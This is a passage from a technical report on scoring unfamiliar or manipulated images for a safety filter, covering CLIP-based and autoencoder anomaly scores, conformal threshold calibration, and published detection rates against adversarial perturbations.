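Shrinkage keeps a direction from looking narrow by chance, but it also widens directions that really are narrow. In the two-axis example, $\rho = 0.1$ lowers the second image's score from 5 to 1.1. Islam and colleagues first rescale every feature to the same variance, which would solve the problem in this example but not for narrow directions that run across several features.

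**Maximum concept matching** needs no clean images, only a list of labels for what counts as familiar. The text encoder turns "a photo of a dog" and similar phrases into vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and the anomaly score is

$$s_{\text{text}}(x) = 1 - \max_i \frac{\exp(\cos(z,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(z,c_j)/\tau)} .$$

The fraction is largest when one label fits much better than the rest. Here it is for three invented pictures and ten labels:

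| Picture | Cosines with the ten labels | Largest fraction, τ = 1 | Largest fraction, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | one at 0.30, nine at 0.20 | 0.109 | 1.00 |
| A dog and a cat | two at 0.30, eight at 0.20 | 0.108 | 0.50 |
| Something unfamiliar | all at 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

At the low temperature, the dog and the cat split the total, so a picture of two familiar animals scores as half unfamiliar. At $\tau = 1$ the values are close together, but a threshold between 0.100 and 0.108 still separates them. In tests of a closely related score, Lee and colleagues found that detection improved as $\tau$ rose to about 0.1 and then levelled off.

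The fraction also doesn't measure how well the labels fit overall. Subtracting 0.15 from every cosine leaves the fraction unchanged, so a picture with one cosine at 0.15 and nine at 0.05 gets the same score as the dog picture, even though no label fits it well.

For embeddings of 512 numbers, the four scores need the following:

| Score | Data | Numbers to store | Work per image, after encoding |
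|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the mean | clean images | 512 | 1 comparison |
| $k$-th nearest image | clean images of every accepted kind | 512 per clean image | 1 comparison per clean image |
| Mahalanobis | well over 512 clean images, or shrinkage | about 263,000 | 1 multiplication by a 512 × 512 matrix |
| Text matching | a list of labels | 512 per label | 1 comparison per label |

The nearest-neighbour score requires storing about 51 million numbers for 100,000 clean images, or 205 megabytes at four bytes each. The comparisons still take far less computation than the encoder. Adaloglou and colleagues measured speeds of 1,382 images per second for an encoder of the common size and 78 for the largest, both on a single graphics processor in batches of 256. The choice of encoder therefore affects the amount of computation more than the choice of score does.

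### Which score finds unfamiliar subjects best?

Adaloglou and colleagues tested several scores on the same large CLIP encoder. NINCO, the unfamiliar collection in the last column, contains photographs that people checked to make sure they show nothing from ImageNet's classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different classes, and each serves once as the familiar data.

| Score | What it needs | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 unfamiliar | ImageNet familiar, NINCO unfamiliar |
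|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest clean image | clean images | 0.876 | 0.982 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis, nearest cluster | clean images | 0.728 | 0.895 | 0.807 |
| Text matching | labels | 0.942 | 0.973 | 0.834 |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | labelled images | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.815 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | labelled images | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.893 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than looking up the nearest clean image, with or without labels. A direction in which the clean images vary little may not separate known subjects from new ones. Part of the problem may also be technical. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, recount that this score seemed unstable on ImageNet and that later work solved much of the problem by normalising the features.

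The relative version subtracts the squared distance to the whole collection, $M_0$, from the squared distance to each class, $M_c$:

$$s_R(x) = \min_c \big( M_c(z) - M_0(z) \big).$$

If an image deviates in a direction unrelated to its class, the deviation adds about the same amount to both terms and cancels out. This probably explains the better results on new subjects, but it is questionable in a safety filter, because the effect of a manipulation that leaves the apparent subject unchanged could also cancel out. The benchmarks above contain no manipulated images, so they don't test whether this happens.

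The relative score needs labelled images, but CLIP can supply rough labels itself. Adaloglou and colleagues gave each clean image the label whose text vector was nearest, trained a single linear layer on these labels, and computed the relative score on its output. This reached 0.884 on NINCO, close to the 0.893 with true labels.

### Why a cosine has no fixed meaning

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the embedding space. In *GP-Adapter*, Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026) plotted both in two dimensions and found distinct clusters with a systematic offset. Such a plot distorts distances, so it is evidence that the offset exists but not a reliable measure of its size.

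The training loss allows an offset between image and caption vectors because it depends only on how captions score relative to each other. A right caption at 0.30 and wrong ones at 0.20 give the same loss as 0.90 and 0.80, since the 0.60 added to every score cancels in the fraction. A cosine of 0.3 can therefore indicate a close match between an image and a caption, but little in common between two images. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't mix label and image vectors in one nearest-neighbour search, where the offset could outweigh the content.

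Distances from different CLIP encoders aren't directly comparable. Suppose a new image lies at a cosine distance of 0.25 from its nearest clean neighbour. That is unusual if the encoder normally places clean images within 0.15 of each other, but ordinary if it places them 0.3 apart. The distance therefore has to be compared with those for clean images from the same encoder, and replacing the encoder means computing all the clean scores again. Text-matching scores aren't directly comparable between labels either. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for instance, has a separate threshold for each concept.

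Datasets' rankings by CLIP distance vary less between encoders than the distances themselves. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used three CLIP encoders to measure how far various datasets lie from a familiar one. Distances between image embeddings put the datasets in much the same order for all three encoders, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. A distance based on text labels was so unstable across encoders that they never relied on it alone.

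### Labels, their wording and a few examples

Lee and colleagues examined why text matching works. On average, a familiar image lies closer to its own label than to any other, and its best cosine similarity with a known label is higher than an unfamiliar image's. The two groups overlap, but adding phrases such as "an unrelated object" to the denominator of the fraction separates them better, because unfamiliar images match these phrases relatively well. With ImageNet as the familiar data and four unfamiliar collections, this version had an average AUROC of 0.93. The best ordinary image classifier they tested averaged 0.88 (calculated from the results for each collection).

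Adding a supposedly unrelated phrase can also make detection considerably worse if the phrase fits the familiar images, as "a photo of a pet" did when those images showed breeds of cats and dogs.

When Lee and colleagues replaced the familiar labels with synonyms and paraphrases, AUROC tended to fall as the new wording moved away from the original in CLIP's text space. The correlation was about −0.42, so this distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the results. A developer therefore can't reliably predict which wording will do harm and has to test each one. Scores that use only image embeddings don't depend on wording. They also suit an assistant that accepts any picture better, because text labels only suit tasks with clearly defined objects, as Vojíř and colleagues point out.

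A developer who has labels can also add a few example images. Saito and colleagues fitted each class with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the stored examples. With 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, average AUROC on four unfamiliar collections rose from 0.908 for text matching alone to 0.921. The gain was largest on a collection of textures, and the method did very slightly worse on one of the two collections of scenes. With one, two or four images per class, it performed about as well as text matching alone. Consistent gains began at eight images per class, or 8,000 labelled images in total. The final score gave the examples a weight of 15% and the labels 85%.

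Memory is a minor concern at this scale. For $C$ classes with $K$ images each, the model's matrices have $CK^2$ entries, or 256,000 here. The 16,000 stored embeddings contain many more, about 8 million numbers.

### What the embedding loses

Captions name what is in a picture but rarely describe its condition. A caption for a photograph of a scratched metal nut will probably mention the nut but not the scratch, so training does little to separate the embeddings of scratched and unscratched nuts. *AnomalyCLIP* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes CLIP as modelling the main object's class more than whether the object is normal or abnormal. The embedding of a scratched part can lie very close to that of a clean one, and any score based on the whole-image embedding will then rate both as ordinary.

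The results on texture images point the same way. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, all six encoders distinguished close-up pictures of surfaces from ImageNet less well than they did unfamiliar plants and animals. The gap was widest for Google's ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, which had an AUROC of 0.99 on the plants and animals and 0.82 on the textures. Some of the texture images may show familiar things, since the overlap with ImageNet's classes is about a quarter, according to a figure cited by Adaloglou and colleagues. But they give an even larger overlap for Places, a collection of scenes that ALIGN and most of the other encoders handled better than the textures.

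Defects are easier to find in the encoder's intermediate results. The usual version of CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into tiles and computes a vector for each tile as well as one for the whole image. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptCLIP*, look up the closest tile of a normal image for every tile of a new one, so that rotated or shifted objects can still be compared, and then measure the difference. A filter could take the largest of these differences as its anomaly score:

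$$s_{\text{tile}}(x) = \max_i \min_j \|F_i - F'_j\|_2 ,$$

where $F_i$ are the tile vectors of the new image and $F'_j$ those of the clean images. Gao and colleagues go further and train a small network on the differences, using images with marked defects. That makes their full system something other than a detector fitted on clean images alone.

Tile vectors also have problems. *FB-CLIP* (2026) reports that plain CLIP, when matched against descriptions of damage, often responds strongly to both the object and the background. A busy background could therefore raise the score of a harmless picture.

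Text matching also loses information by keeping only the best label. If one image has cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 with three labels and another has 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25, both have a best cosine of 0.30, although their second-closest labels differ. Islam and colleagues keep the cosines with all labels, from several layers of the encoder, and apply the Mahalanobis distance to these cosines together with the image features. With one medical version of CLIP, this method reached an AUROC of 0.875 on tissue images from unfamiliar sources. With another, the image features alone did better, so it isn't clear that the labels add much.

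### The same four deviations under both scores

The entries below come from different datasets and encoders, so they indicate where each score works but not how much the two scores would differ on the same images.

| Deviation | Reconstruction error | Distance between CLIP embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | erratic, AUROC between 0.04 and 0.97 (measured) | usually high, AUROC between 0.84 and 0.98 for the nearest clean image (measured) |
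| Degraded picture | higher with noise, lower with blur (inferred) | slightly higher with mild noise or blur (inferred) |
| Faint perturbation | mostly missed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, caught at 32/255 (measured) | no better than chance if the attacker targets the encoder (measured); low if the attacker targets another model (inferred) |
| Patch | diluted over the whole image (inferred) | depends on what the patch shows (inferred) |

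The contrast is clearest for new subjects. Vojíř and colleagues show that simple classifiers on pretrained features easily flag the house numbers that Yong and colleagues' autoencoder missed, using the same pair of datasets. CLIP has an advantage because its enormous training set certainly contained many subjects missing from the developer's collection.

This strength has drawbacks for a safety filter, because harmless photographs of new subjects get high scores too, and a manipulated photograph of a familiar subject may still get a low one.

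Lee and colleagues tested degraded pictures, and AUROC held up well under most kinds of noise and blur. But they degraded both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images can still score higher than the familiar ones even if every score rises, so we can't tell from this test whether a blurred clean photograph would exceed a threshold set on sharp ones. With an autoencoder, whether the score rises or falls probably depends on the damage, because blur removes fine detail and makes a picture easier to copy, while random noise is hard to copy.

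Adaloglou and colleagues tested the faint perturbations by altering unfamiliar images until their embeddings matched those of familiar ones, which attacks the detector itself. An attacker targeting a different model has no particular reason to move the CLIP embedding. That attacker's perturbation may change the embedding about as little as mild noise does, in which case the filter would miss the attack even if the attacker didn't know the filter existed.

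A patch with an abstract pattern in one corner of an otherwise ordinary street scene may barely move the image's embedding, whereas a patch with a large, recognisable object may move it a long way. Tile vectors should help detect the abstract pattern. An encoder that divides the picture into 14 × 14 tiles produces 196 vectors, and a patch that covers 1% of the picture falls on fewer than ten tiles, where it can dominate the content. This requires storing 196 vectors per clean image instead of one, or almost two million for a collection of 10,000.

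## How is the threshold set so that a chosen share of clean images is blocked?

The developer first decides what share of clean images the filter may block, say 5%, and then looks for the score that only this share of clean images exceeds. The procedure is the same for reconstruction error, CLIP distance and any other anomaly score:

1. Split the clean images at random into a training set and a calibration set.
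2. Fit the detector on the training set, by training the autoencoder or storing the embeddings.
3. Score every image in the calibration set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at the 95% mark of the sorted list as the threshold.

About 5% of the calibration images score above this threshold, so about 5% of new clean images should too, if they are the same kind of image.

The calibration images have to be clean. Suppose the threshold is set to block 5% of 1,000 calibration images, but 20 of them are manipulated and get very high scores. Those 20 are among the roughly 50 images above the threshold, so the filter blocks only about 3% of clean images and misses more attacks than it would at 5%.

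### Why the training images give too low a threshold

An autoencoder usually has smaller errors on its training images than on new clean images, because training reduces those errors. Setting the threshold on the training images instead of splitting the data would save data, but it would usually block more than the chosen share of new clean images. Suppose the errors follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.003 and a mean of 0.004 for training images and 0.005 for new clean ones. A threshold of 0.0089 then blocks 5% of the training images but 9.5% of the new ones.

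Scores based on embeddings have the same problem in other forms. In a nearest-neighbour search, each stored image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With $k=1$, all the training scores are therefore zero, so a threshold set from them is also zero and blocks practically every new image. Leaving each image out of its own search largely fixes this.

For the Mahalanobis distance, the error can be very large and is harder to notice. The mean and covariance matrix come from the training images, so they fit those images better than new ones. If 2,000 embeddings of 512 numbers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance averages 512 for the training images and 689 for new images from the same source. A threshold that blocks 5% of the training images would block more than 99% of new clean ones. With 100,000 training images, a threshold set the same way would block about 6% of new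 clean images.

### What common software does

DataEval, a Python library for checking image datasets, has a setting called `threshold_perc`, the percentage of reference images that count as normal, which defaults to 95. A single command trains the autoencoder and then sets the threshold from the same images, so the filter will probably block more than 5% of new clean images. The excess depends on how closely the autoencoder has fitted its training data.

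The setting comes from Alibi Detect, a library by the company Seldon that DataEval's *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection Tutorial* credits for its autoencoder. Alibi Detect has separate commands for training the detector and setting the threshold. According to Seldon's published source code, the second command sets the threshold at a percentile, again 95 by default, of the scores of whatever images the developer supplies. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by supplying a calibration set.

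However, Seldon's *Auto-Encoder* guide suggests taking a batch of normal and unusual images, estimating what percentage is normal, and entering that percentage. Suppose a batch has 900 clean images and 100 unusual ones, and the developer enters 90. The threshold then marks the 100 images with the highest scores. If 60 of these are unusual, the other 40 are clean, which is a false-positive rate of 4.4%. A score that separated the two groups better would give a lower rate. The percentage entered therefore describes the batch and doesn't fix the false-positive rate. DataEval's *Out-of-Distribution VAE* page gives a similar example, with a setting of 85 because about 15% of the training set is unusual.

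An earlier version of DataEval, documented on its *OOD_AE* page, set the threshold at the 100th percentile by default, which is the highest training score. The false-positive rate then depends on the size of the training set, since the highest of 100,000 scores is usually well above the highest of 100. DataEval's current nearest-neighbour detector uses the 95th percentile and sets its threshold from the stored reference images.

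MATLAB has a similar setting but, as is common in OOD research, swaps the meanings of "positive" and "negative" used here. A "true positive goal" of 0.95 in MATLAB is a false-positive rate of 5% in this report's terms.

### The conformal rule

A plain percentile is slightly too low when the calibration set is small. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that attach error guarantees to the output of any model, corrects for this. Let $S_{(1)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$ be the sorted scores of the $n$ calibration images, and $a$ the target false-positive rate. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score:

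$$t = S_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 images and a target of 5%, $(n+1)(1-a)$ is 950.95, so $k = 951$ and 49 calibration images lie above the threshold.

We use $n+1$ because a new clean image is ranked together with the 1,000 calibration images. If only chance separates it from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. The filter blocks the image if its score is above the 951st-lowest calibration score, which puts it in the top 50 ranks. This happens with probability $50/1001$, or just under 5%.

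This argument requires the images to be **exchangeable**, meaning that every order of the 1,001 images is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't require independence. It also shows that the guarantee holds for any score function, even if the model behind it fits the data badly and the calibration set is small. The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter either, and tied scores can only lower the false-positive rate. The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because new images are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images.

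The conformal rule also requires a minimum number of images. The rank $k$ can't be higher than $n$, so $n$ must be at least $1/a - 1$, which is 19 images for a target of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer images, $k$ is higher than the number of scores in the list, so no finite threshold can guarantee the target and the filter has to let everything through.

The difference from a plain percentile is small in most cases. Alibi Detect's percentile function interpolates between neighbouring scores. At a setting of 95, which targets a 5% false-positive rate, the average rate is 5.1% with 1,000 calibration images and 5.9% with 100. The gap is proportionally larger for strict targets. At a setting of 99.9 with 1,000 images, the average rate is about 0.2%, twice the intended 0.1%.

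### How far off a single calibration set can be

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn and over new images. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a company that buys one expensive collection of clean data and builds its detector on it. Good average performance across other companies' collections is of little use to that company. If its calibration images happen to have low scores, the threshold is too low, and the filter blocks too many clean images until the threshold is changed.

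The size of this error is predictable. Bates and colleagues use an earlier theorem about the false-positive rate actually obtained with one calibration set. If the images are independent and the scores continuous, the rate follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{rate} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k).$$

For 1,000 images and a target of 5%, this is Beta(50, 951), with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for three sizes of calibration set:

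| Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Average rate | Standard deviation | Range for nine sets in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 951st | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st | 5.0% | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the theorem on photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 extra images from the SVHN dataset into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a target false-positive rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had nearly the parameters the theorem predicts.

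The theorem can also help explain why a detector misses its target. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' test of MagNet's error detector, thresholds set on 5,000 clean images for a 5% false-positive rate blocked only 0.5% to 0.9% of clean images. With 5,000 independent calibration images, the standard deviation of the false-positive rate is 0.3 points, so an unlucky calibration set can't explain a shortfall of more than 4 points. Either the test images differed from the calibration images, or the procedure didn't set the threshold as intended.

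A strict target needs many more images for the same relative precision. The standard deviation of the actual false-positive rate, as a fraction of the target, is roughly $1/\sqrt{na}$, where $na$ is about the number of calibration images above the threshold. With 100 images above the threshold, the actual rate is typically off by a tenth of the target. That requires 2,000 calibration images for a target of 5%, 10,000 for 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%. With 99 calibration images, the minimum for a 1% target, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the actual rate exceeds 2% in about one case in seven.

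These figures assume that each calibration image adds new information. A thousand frames from a few minutes of video are nearly identical, so the rate will vary far more than the table suggests. A developer working with video should take calibration frames from many separate recordings.

Even a false-positive rate of exactly 5% is an average over all kinds of clean images. For example, if 90% of the clean images are photographs and 10% are scanned documents, a filter that blocks 2% of the photographs and 32% of the documents has a false-positive rate of 5%.

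### A stricter threshold for the calibration set at hand

If the threshold is the 951st lowest of 1,000 calibration scores, the actual false-positive rate exceeds 5% for 48% of calibration sets. A developer who has promised to stay below 5% can use a higher score from the same list as the threshold.

To see how much higher, let $q$ be the score that exactly 5% of all clean images exceed. Nobody knows $q$, but the number of calibration images above it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50. If the developer uses the 960th score as the threshold, 40 calibration images lie above it. The threshold is too low if it is below $q$, which can happen only if at most 40 calibration images lie above $q$. The probability of that is about 8%, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that the false-positive rate is no more than 5%. With the 959th score, the probability would be just over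 10%, which is too high for 90% confidence.

| Calibration images | Rank for 90% confidence in a rate of at most 5% | Average rate at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99th | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 960th | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,529th | 4.7% |

The last column shows the drawback of the extra confidence, since a filter that blocks fewer clean images also catches fewer attacks. The drawback is large with 100 images and almost negligible with 10,000. The extra confidence also raises the minimum number of images, to 230 for a 1% target and 2,302 for 0.1%.

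This calculation is valid only if the developer fixes the rank in advance. A developer who tries twenty thresholds and keeps the most convenient one has twenty chances of an unlucky error. Bates and colleagues therefore derive bounds that hold for all thresholds at once. In their example with 1,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, a threshold with an average rate of 2.5% has an upper bound of 3.77%. If the rank were fixed in advance, the bound would be about 3.1%.

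They shaped this bound to work well at low rates. A standard alternative, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, adds the same margin at every threshold. With 1,000 images, that margin is 3.9 percentage points, which is too large to certify a rate of 1%. Their bound can certify rates as low as about 0.5% with the same images.

Novello and colleagues apply the same correction to published benchmarks, because a false-positive rate or AUROC measured on a finite test set also varies by chance. They propose reporting a cautious value that, with high probability, is no better than the detector's true performance. This matters most when someone has to certify a detector for safety-critical use.

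### Fitted distributions

Some developers calculate the threshold from a curve fitted to the clean scores instead of counting ranks. The simplest version sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.13% of clean images lie above it. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer right tail, the share is 1.8%, about 14 times as many. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the share is only guaranteed to be at most 10%.

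Anomaly scores often have a long upper tail, since reconstruction errors can't fall below zero but a few clean images are very hard to reconstruct. One detector described in DataEval's *Distribution Shift* page, which trains a classifier to tell new images from reference images, still puts its threshold two standard deviations above the average score that pure noise would produce. If those scores followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of them would exceed the threshold, compared with 5.0% for an exponential distribution. Another program, frd_score, assumes a normal distribution by default when it estimates the 95th percentile, but it can also find that point by counting scores.

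A fitted curve makes sense when there are too few calibration images to set the threshold by counting. Ten images are enough to estimate a rough mean and standard deviation, but too few for the conformal rule to set a 5% threshold. However, the fitted curve lacks the conformal rule's guarantee, and its error is largest in the tail, where the threshold lies and where there are few images to reveal a bad fit.

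### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) gives the most thorough description of a fitted threshold. Its monitor for self-driving cars, SelfOracle, checks frames from the front camera and is meant to raise an alarm several seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road.

SelfOracle's autoencoder learns from frames of normal driving in a simulator, recorded on three tracks in fair weather. The anomaly score is the mean squared error. Stocco and colleagues assume that the error of each pixel follows a normal distribution with its own variance. The sum of the squared errors then roughly follows a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and has a longer tail on the right than a normal one. They fit its two parameters, the shape $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$, to the errors on the training frames by maximum likelihood.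 If $F$ is the fitted cumulative distribution and $\epsilon$ the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept, the threshold is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon).$$

The gamma distribution fitted to one autoencoder's errors has $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, which gives an average error of 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 to block 5% of clean images, or 0.065 to block 1%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 1% threshold at 0.061, but under the gamma distribution that threshold would block about 2% of clean images.

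SelfOracle compares the threshold with the average error over the last few frames, so that a single odd frame doesn't stop the car. Stocco and colleagues ran 72 simulations with three driving networks, some in the training conditions and others with added darkness, rain, snow or fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds and counted how many windows in normal conditions caused a false alarm and how many shortly before a crash caused a correct one.

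The study compared six detectors: four autoencoders, a network that predicts the next frame from the previous ones, and its own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures distance between an image classifier's features. "Crashes" in the table include leaving the road, and the AUROC measures how well each detector separates windows before a crash from other windows.

| Source of the score | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Crashes predicted | False alarms, 1% target | Crashes predicted |
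|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.92 | 4.6% | 77% | 0.2% | 56% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.91 | 5.2% | 72% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.91 | 4.5% | 56% | 0.9% | 11% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.86 | 2.2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Next-frame prediction | 0.92 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepRoad | 0.80 | 5.4% | 33% | 4.0% | 21% |

In their introduction, Stocco and colleagues say their autoencoder predicted 77% of crashes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In their results, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that gave 77% was 4.6%. With the threshold set for a target rate of 1%, the same autoencoder predicted 56% of crashes.

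The match between 4.6% and 5% is weak evidence that the gamma distribution fits, although they regard it as confirmation, because the threshold was calculated for single frames, while the alarm uses a running average and the result counts whole windows. Averaging lowers the number of false alarms and counting by windows tends to raise it, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. At the 1% target, the match is poor for most of the scores.

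A bad fit can set the threshold far too high, as happened with next-frame prediction. The method's AUROC was practically the same as the best autoencoder's, so its scores separated dangerous from harmless windows about equally well. But the fitted threshold caused no false alarms in more than 23,000 normal windows and missed nine crashes in ten. Stocco and colleagues could instead have ranked the scores of held-out normal windows and lowered the threshold until 5% of those windows scored above it, which was the false-alarm rate they were prepared to accept.

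### Very low rates

A filter that checks millions of images may need a false-positive rate of 0.01%, for which the conformal rule requires at least 9,999 calibration images. With fewer, the developer has to extrapolate beyond the highest observed score. Extreme-value theory provides a curve for this purpose, the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes only the tail. The developer picks a high starting score $u$, for example the one that 5% of calibration images exceed, and fits the curve to the excesses over $u$. The estimated share of clean images above a threshold $t$ is then

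$$P(S > t) \approx 0.05\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential.

Unlike a gamma or normal fit, the tail fit isn't distorted by the bulk of ordinary scores. But 1,000 calibration images leave only 50 excesses to fit, which is hardly enough to distinguish $\xi = 0$ from $\xi = 0.2$. For a target of 0.01%, the threshold is $6.2\,\sigma$ above $u$ if $\xi = 0$ and $12.3\,\sigma$ above it if $\xi = 0.2$. A developer who assumes an exponential tail ($\xi = 0$) when $\xi$ is really 0.2 gets a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, nine times the target. Collecting more clean images is safer where possible.

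Stocco and colleagues suggested target false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.01% for SelfOracle. At targets below 1%, however, it raised fewer false alarms but predicted almost no crashes, which made it useless.

### Setting a threshold without attack images

None of these methods uses a manipulated image. The false-positive rate concerns only clean images, so clean scores are enough to control it.

For the same reason, the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate, which depends on how manipulated images score. If a detector ignored the image and returned a random number, the conformal rule would still give it a false-positive rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of attacks. Two of SelfOracle's autoencoders had almost the same false-alarm rate, 4.5% and 4.6%, but one predicted 56% of the crashes and the other 77%. According to DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution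 samples*, an autoencoder trained on the digits 0 to 7 should pass about 95% of familiar digits and detect between 20% and 80% of the unfamiliar 8s and 9s.

The detection rate can be lower than the false-positive rate. In Yong and colleagues' test, unfamiliar house numbers nearly always had lower reconstruction errors than the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs. A threshold that blocks 5% of the photographs would probably block almost none of the house numbers.

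A developer who has attack images can use them to compare detectors, or to decide whether a detector catches enough attacks at a 5% false-positive rate to be worth using. Using them to set the threshold is riskier. Novello and colleagues describe a common benchmark measure, the share of clean images a detector blocks when its threshold is set to catch 95% of a particular collection of OOD images. In a working filter, a threshold set this way would depend on the chosen collection, and so would the false-positive rate. Attacks fainter than those in the collection could still get through.

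## How many manipulated images are caught at a fixed false-positive rate?

Most papers report AUROC as their measure of detection, which can mislead. Suppose the scores of clean and manipulated images follow two normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.90 then means the filter catches about 57% of manipulated images at a false-positive rate of 5%, 30% at 1% and 10% at 0.1%.

### From AUROC to a detection rate

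To derive these figures, give the clean scores a mean of 0 and the manipulated ones a mean of $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random manipulated score and a random clean one has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so $A = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The threshold for a false-positive rate $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(1-a)$, and the detection rate is

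$$D = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-a)\right).$$

| AUROC | Detection rate at 5% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

The formula can be far off if the spreads differ. All three cases below have an AUROC of 0.90:

| Spread of manipulated scores | Detection rate at 5% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
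|---|---|---|---|
| half that of clean scores | 34% | 4% | 0.05% |
| the same | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| twice that of clean scores | 73% | 61% | 46% |

A strict threshold misses nearly all attacks when their scores cluster a little above the average for clean images. If the scores are widely spread, it can catch some attacks because they score very high, though others still look ordinary.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports both AUROC and detection rate, so its results can be used to check the formula. Across seven versions of a detector tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.947 to 0.987, and the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate ranged from 74.1% to 92.9%. The formula predicts all seven detection rates to within about 1.2 percentage points. This supports the formula for one detector and one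 attack at a 5% false-positive rate, but not at 0.1%, where the detection rate depends on the extreme tail of the score distribution.

A weaker bound holds for any distribution. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the detection rate, so the area under the curve, $A$, is at least $D(1-a)$. $D$ is therefore at most $A/(1-a)$. This bound is useful for very bad detectors.

### Faint perturbations

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 standard OOD scores on attacked images. All 16 depend on the features or outputs of a trained classifier, which the attacks targeted. One attack, PGD, changes an image in repeated small steps that make the classifier's answer worse. On ImageNet photographs changed by at most 4/255 per pixel, 12 of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 0.06, so they nearly always rated an attacked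 image as more normal than a clean one. A recent score called SCALE had an AUROC of 0.002. By the bound above, a filter that used SCALE to block 5% of clean images would catch at most 0.2% of these attacks.

Many of these scores use low classifier confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar image. PGD keeps altering the image after the classifier's answer has changed, so the classifier probably ends up with very high confidence in a wrong answer. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the answer and stops near that point. This would explain why the simplest score, based on the classifier's highest class probability, had an AUROC of 0.44 for PGD and 0.87 for DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

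Mahalanobis distance did much better on PGD, with an AUROC of 0.9995 on the ImageNet photographs, but its AUROC on DeepFool was only 0.49. The relative version reached 0.95 on PGD and 0.65 on DeepFool. When the attack could change one square region of the image without limit, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.90 and the relative one 0.51. The relative distance is the better CLIP score for new subjects, but that is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks.

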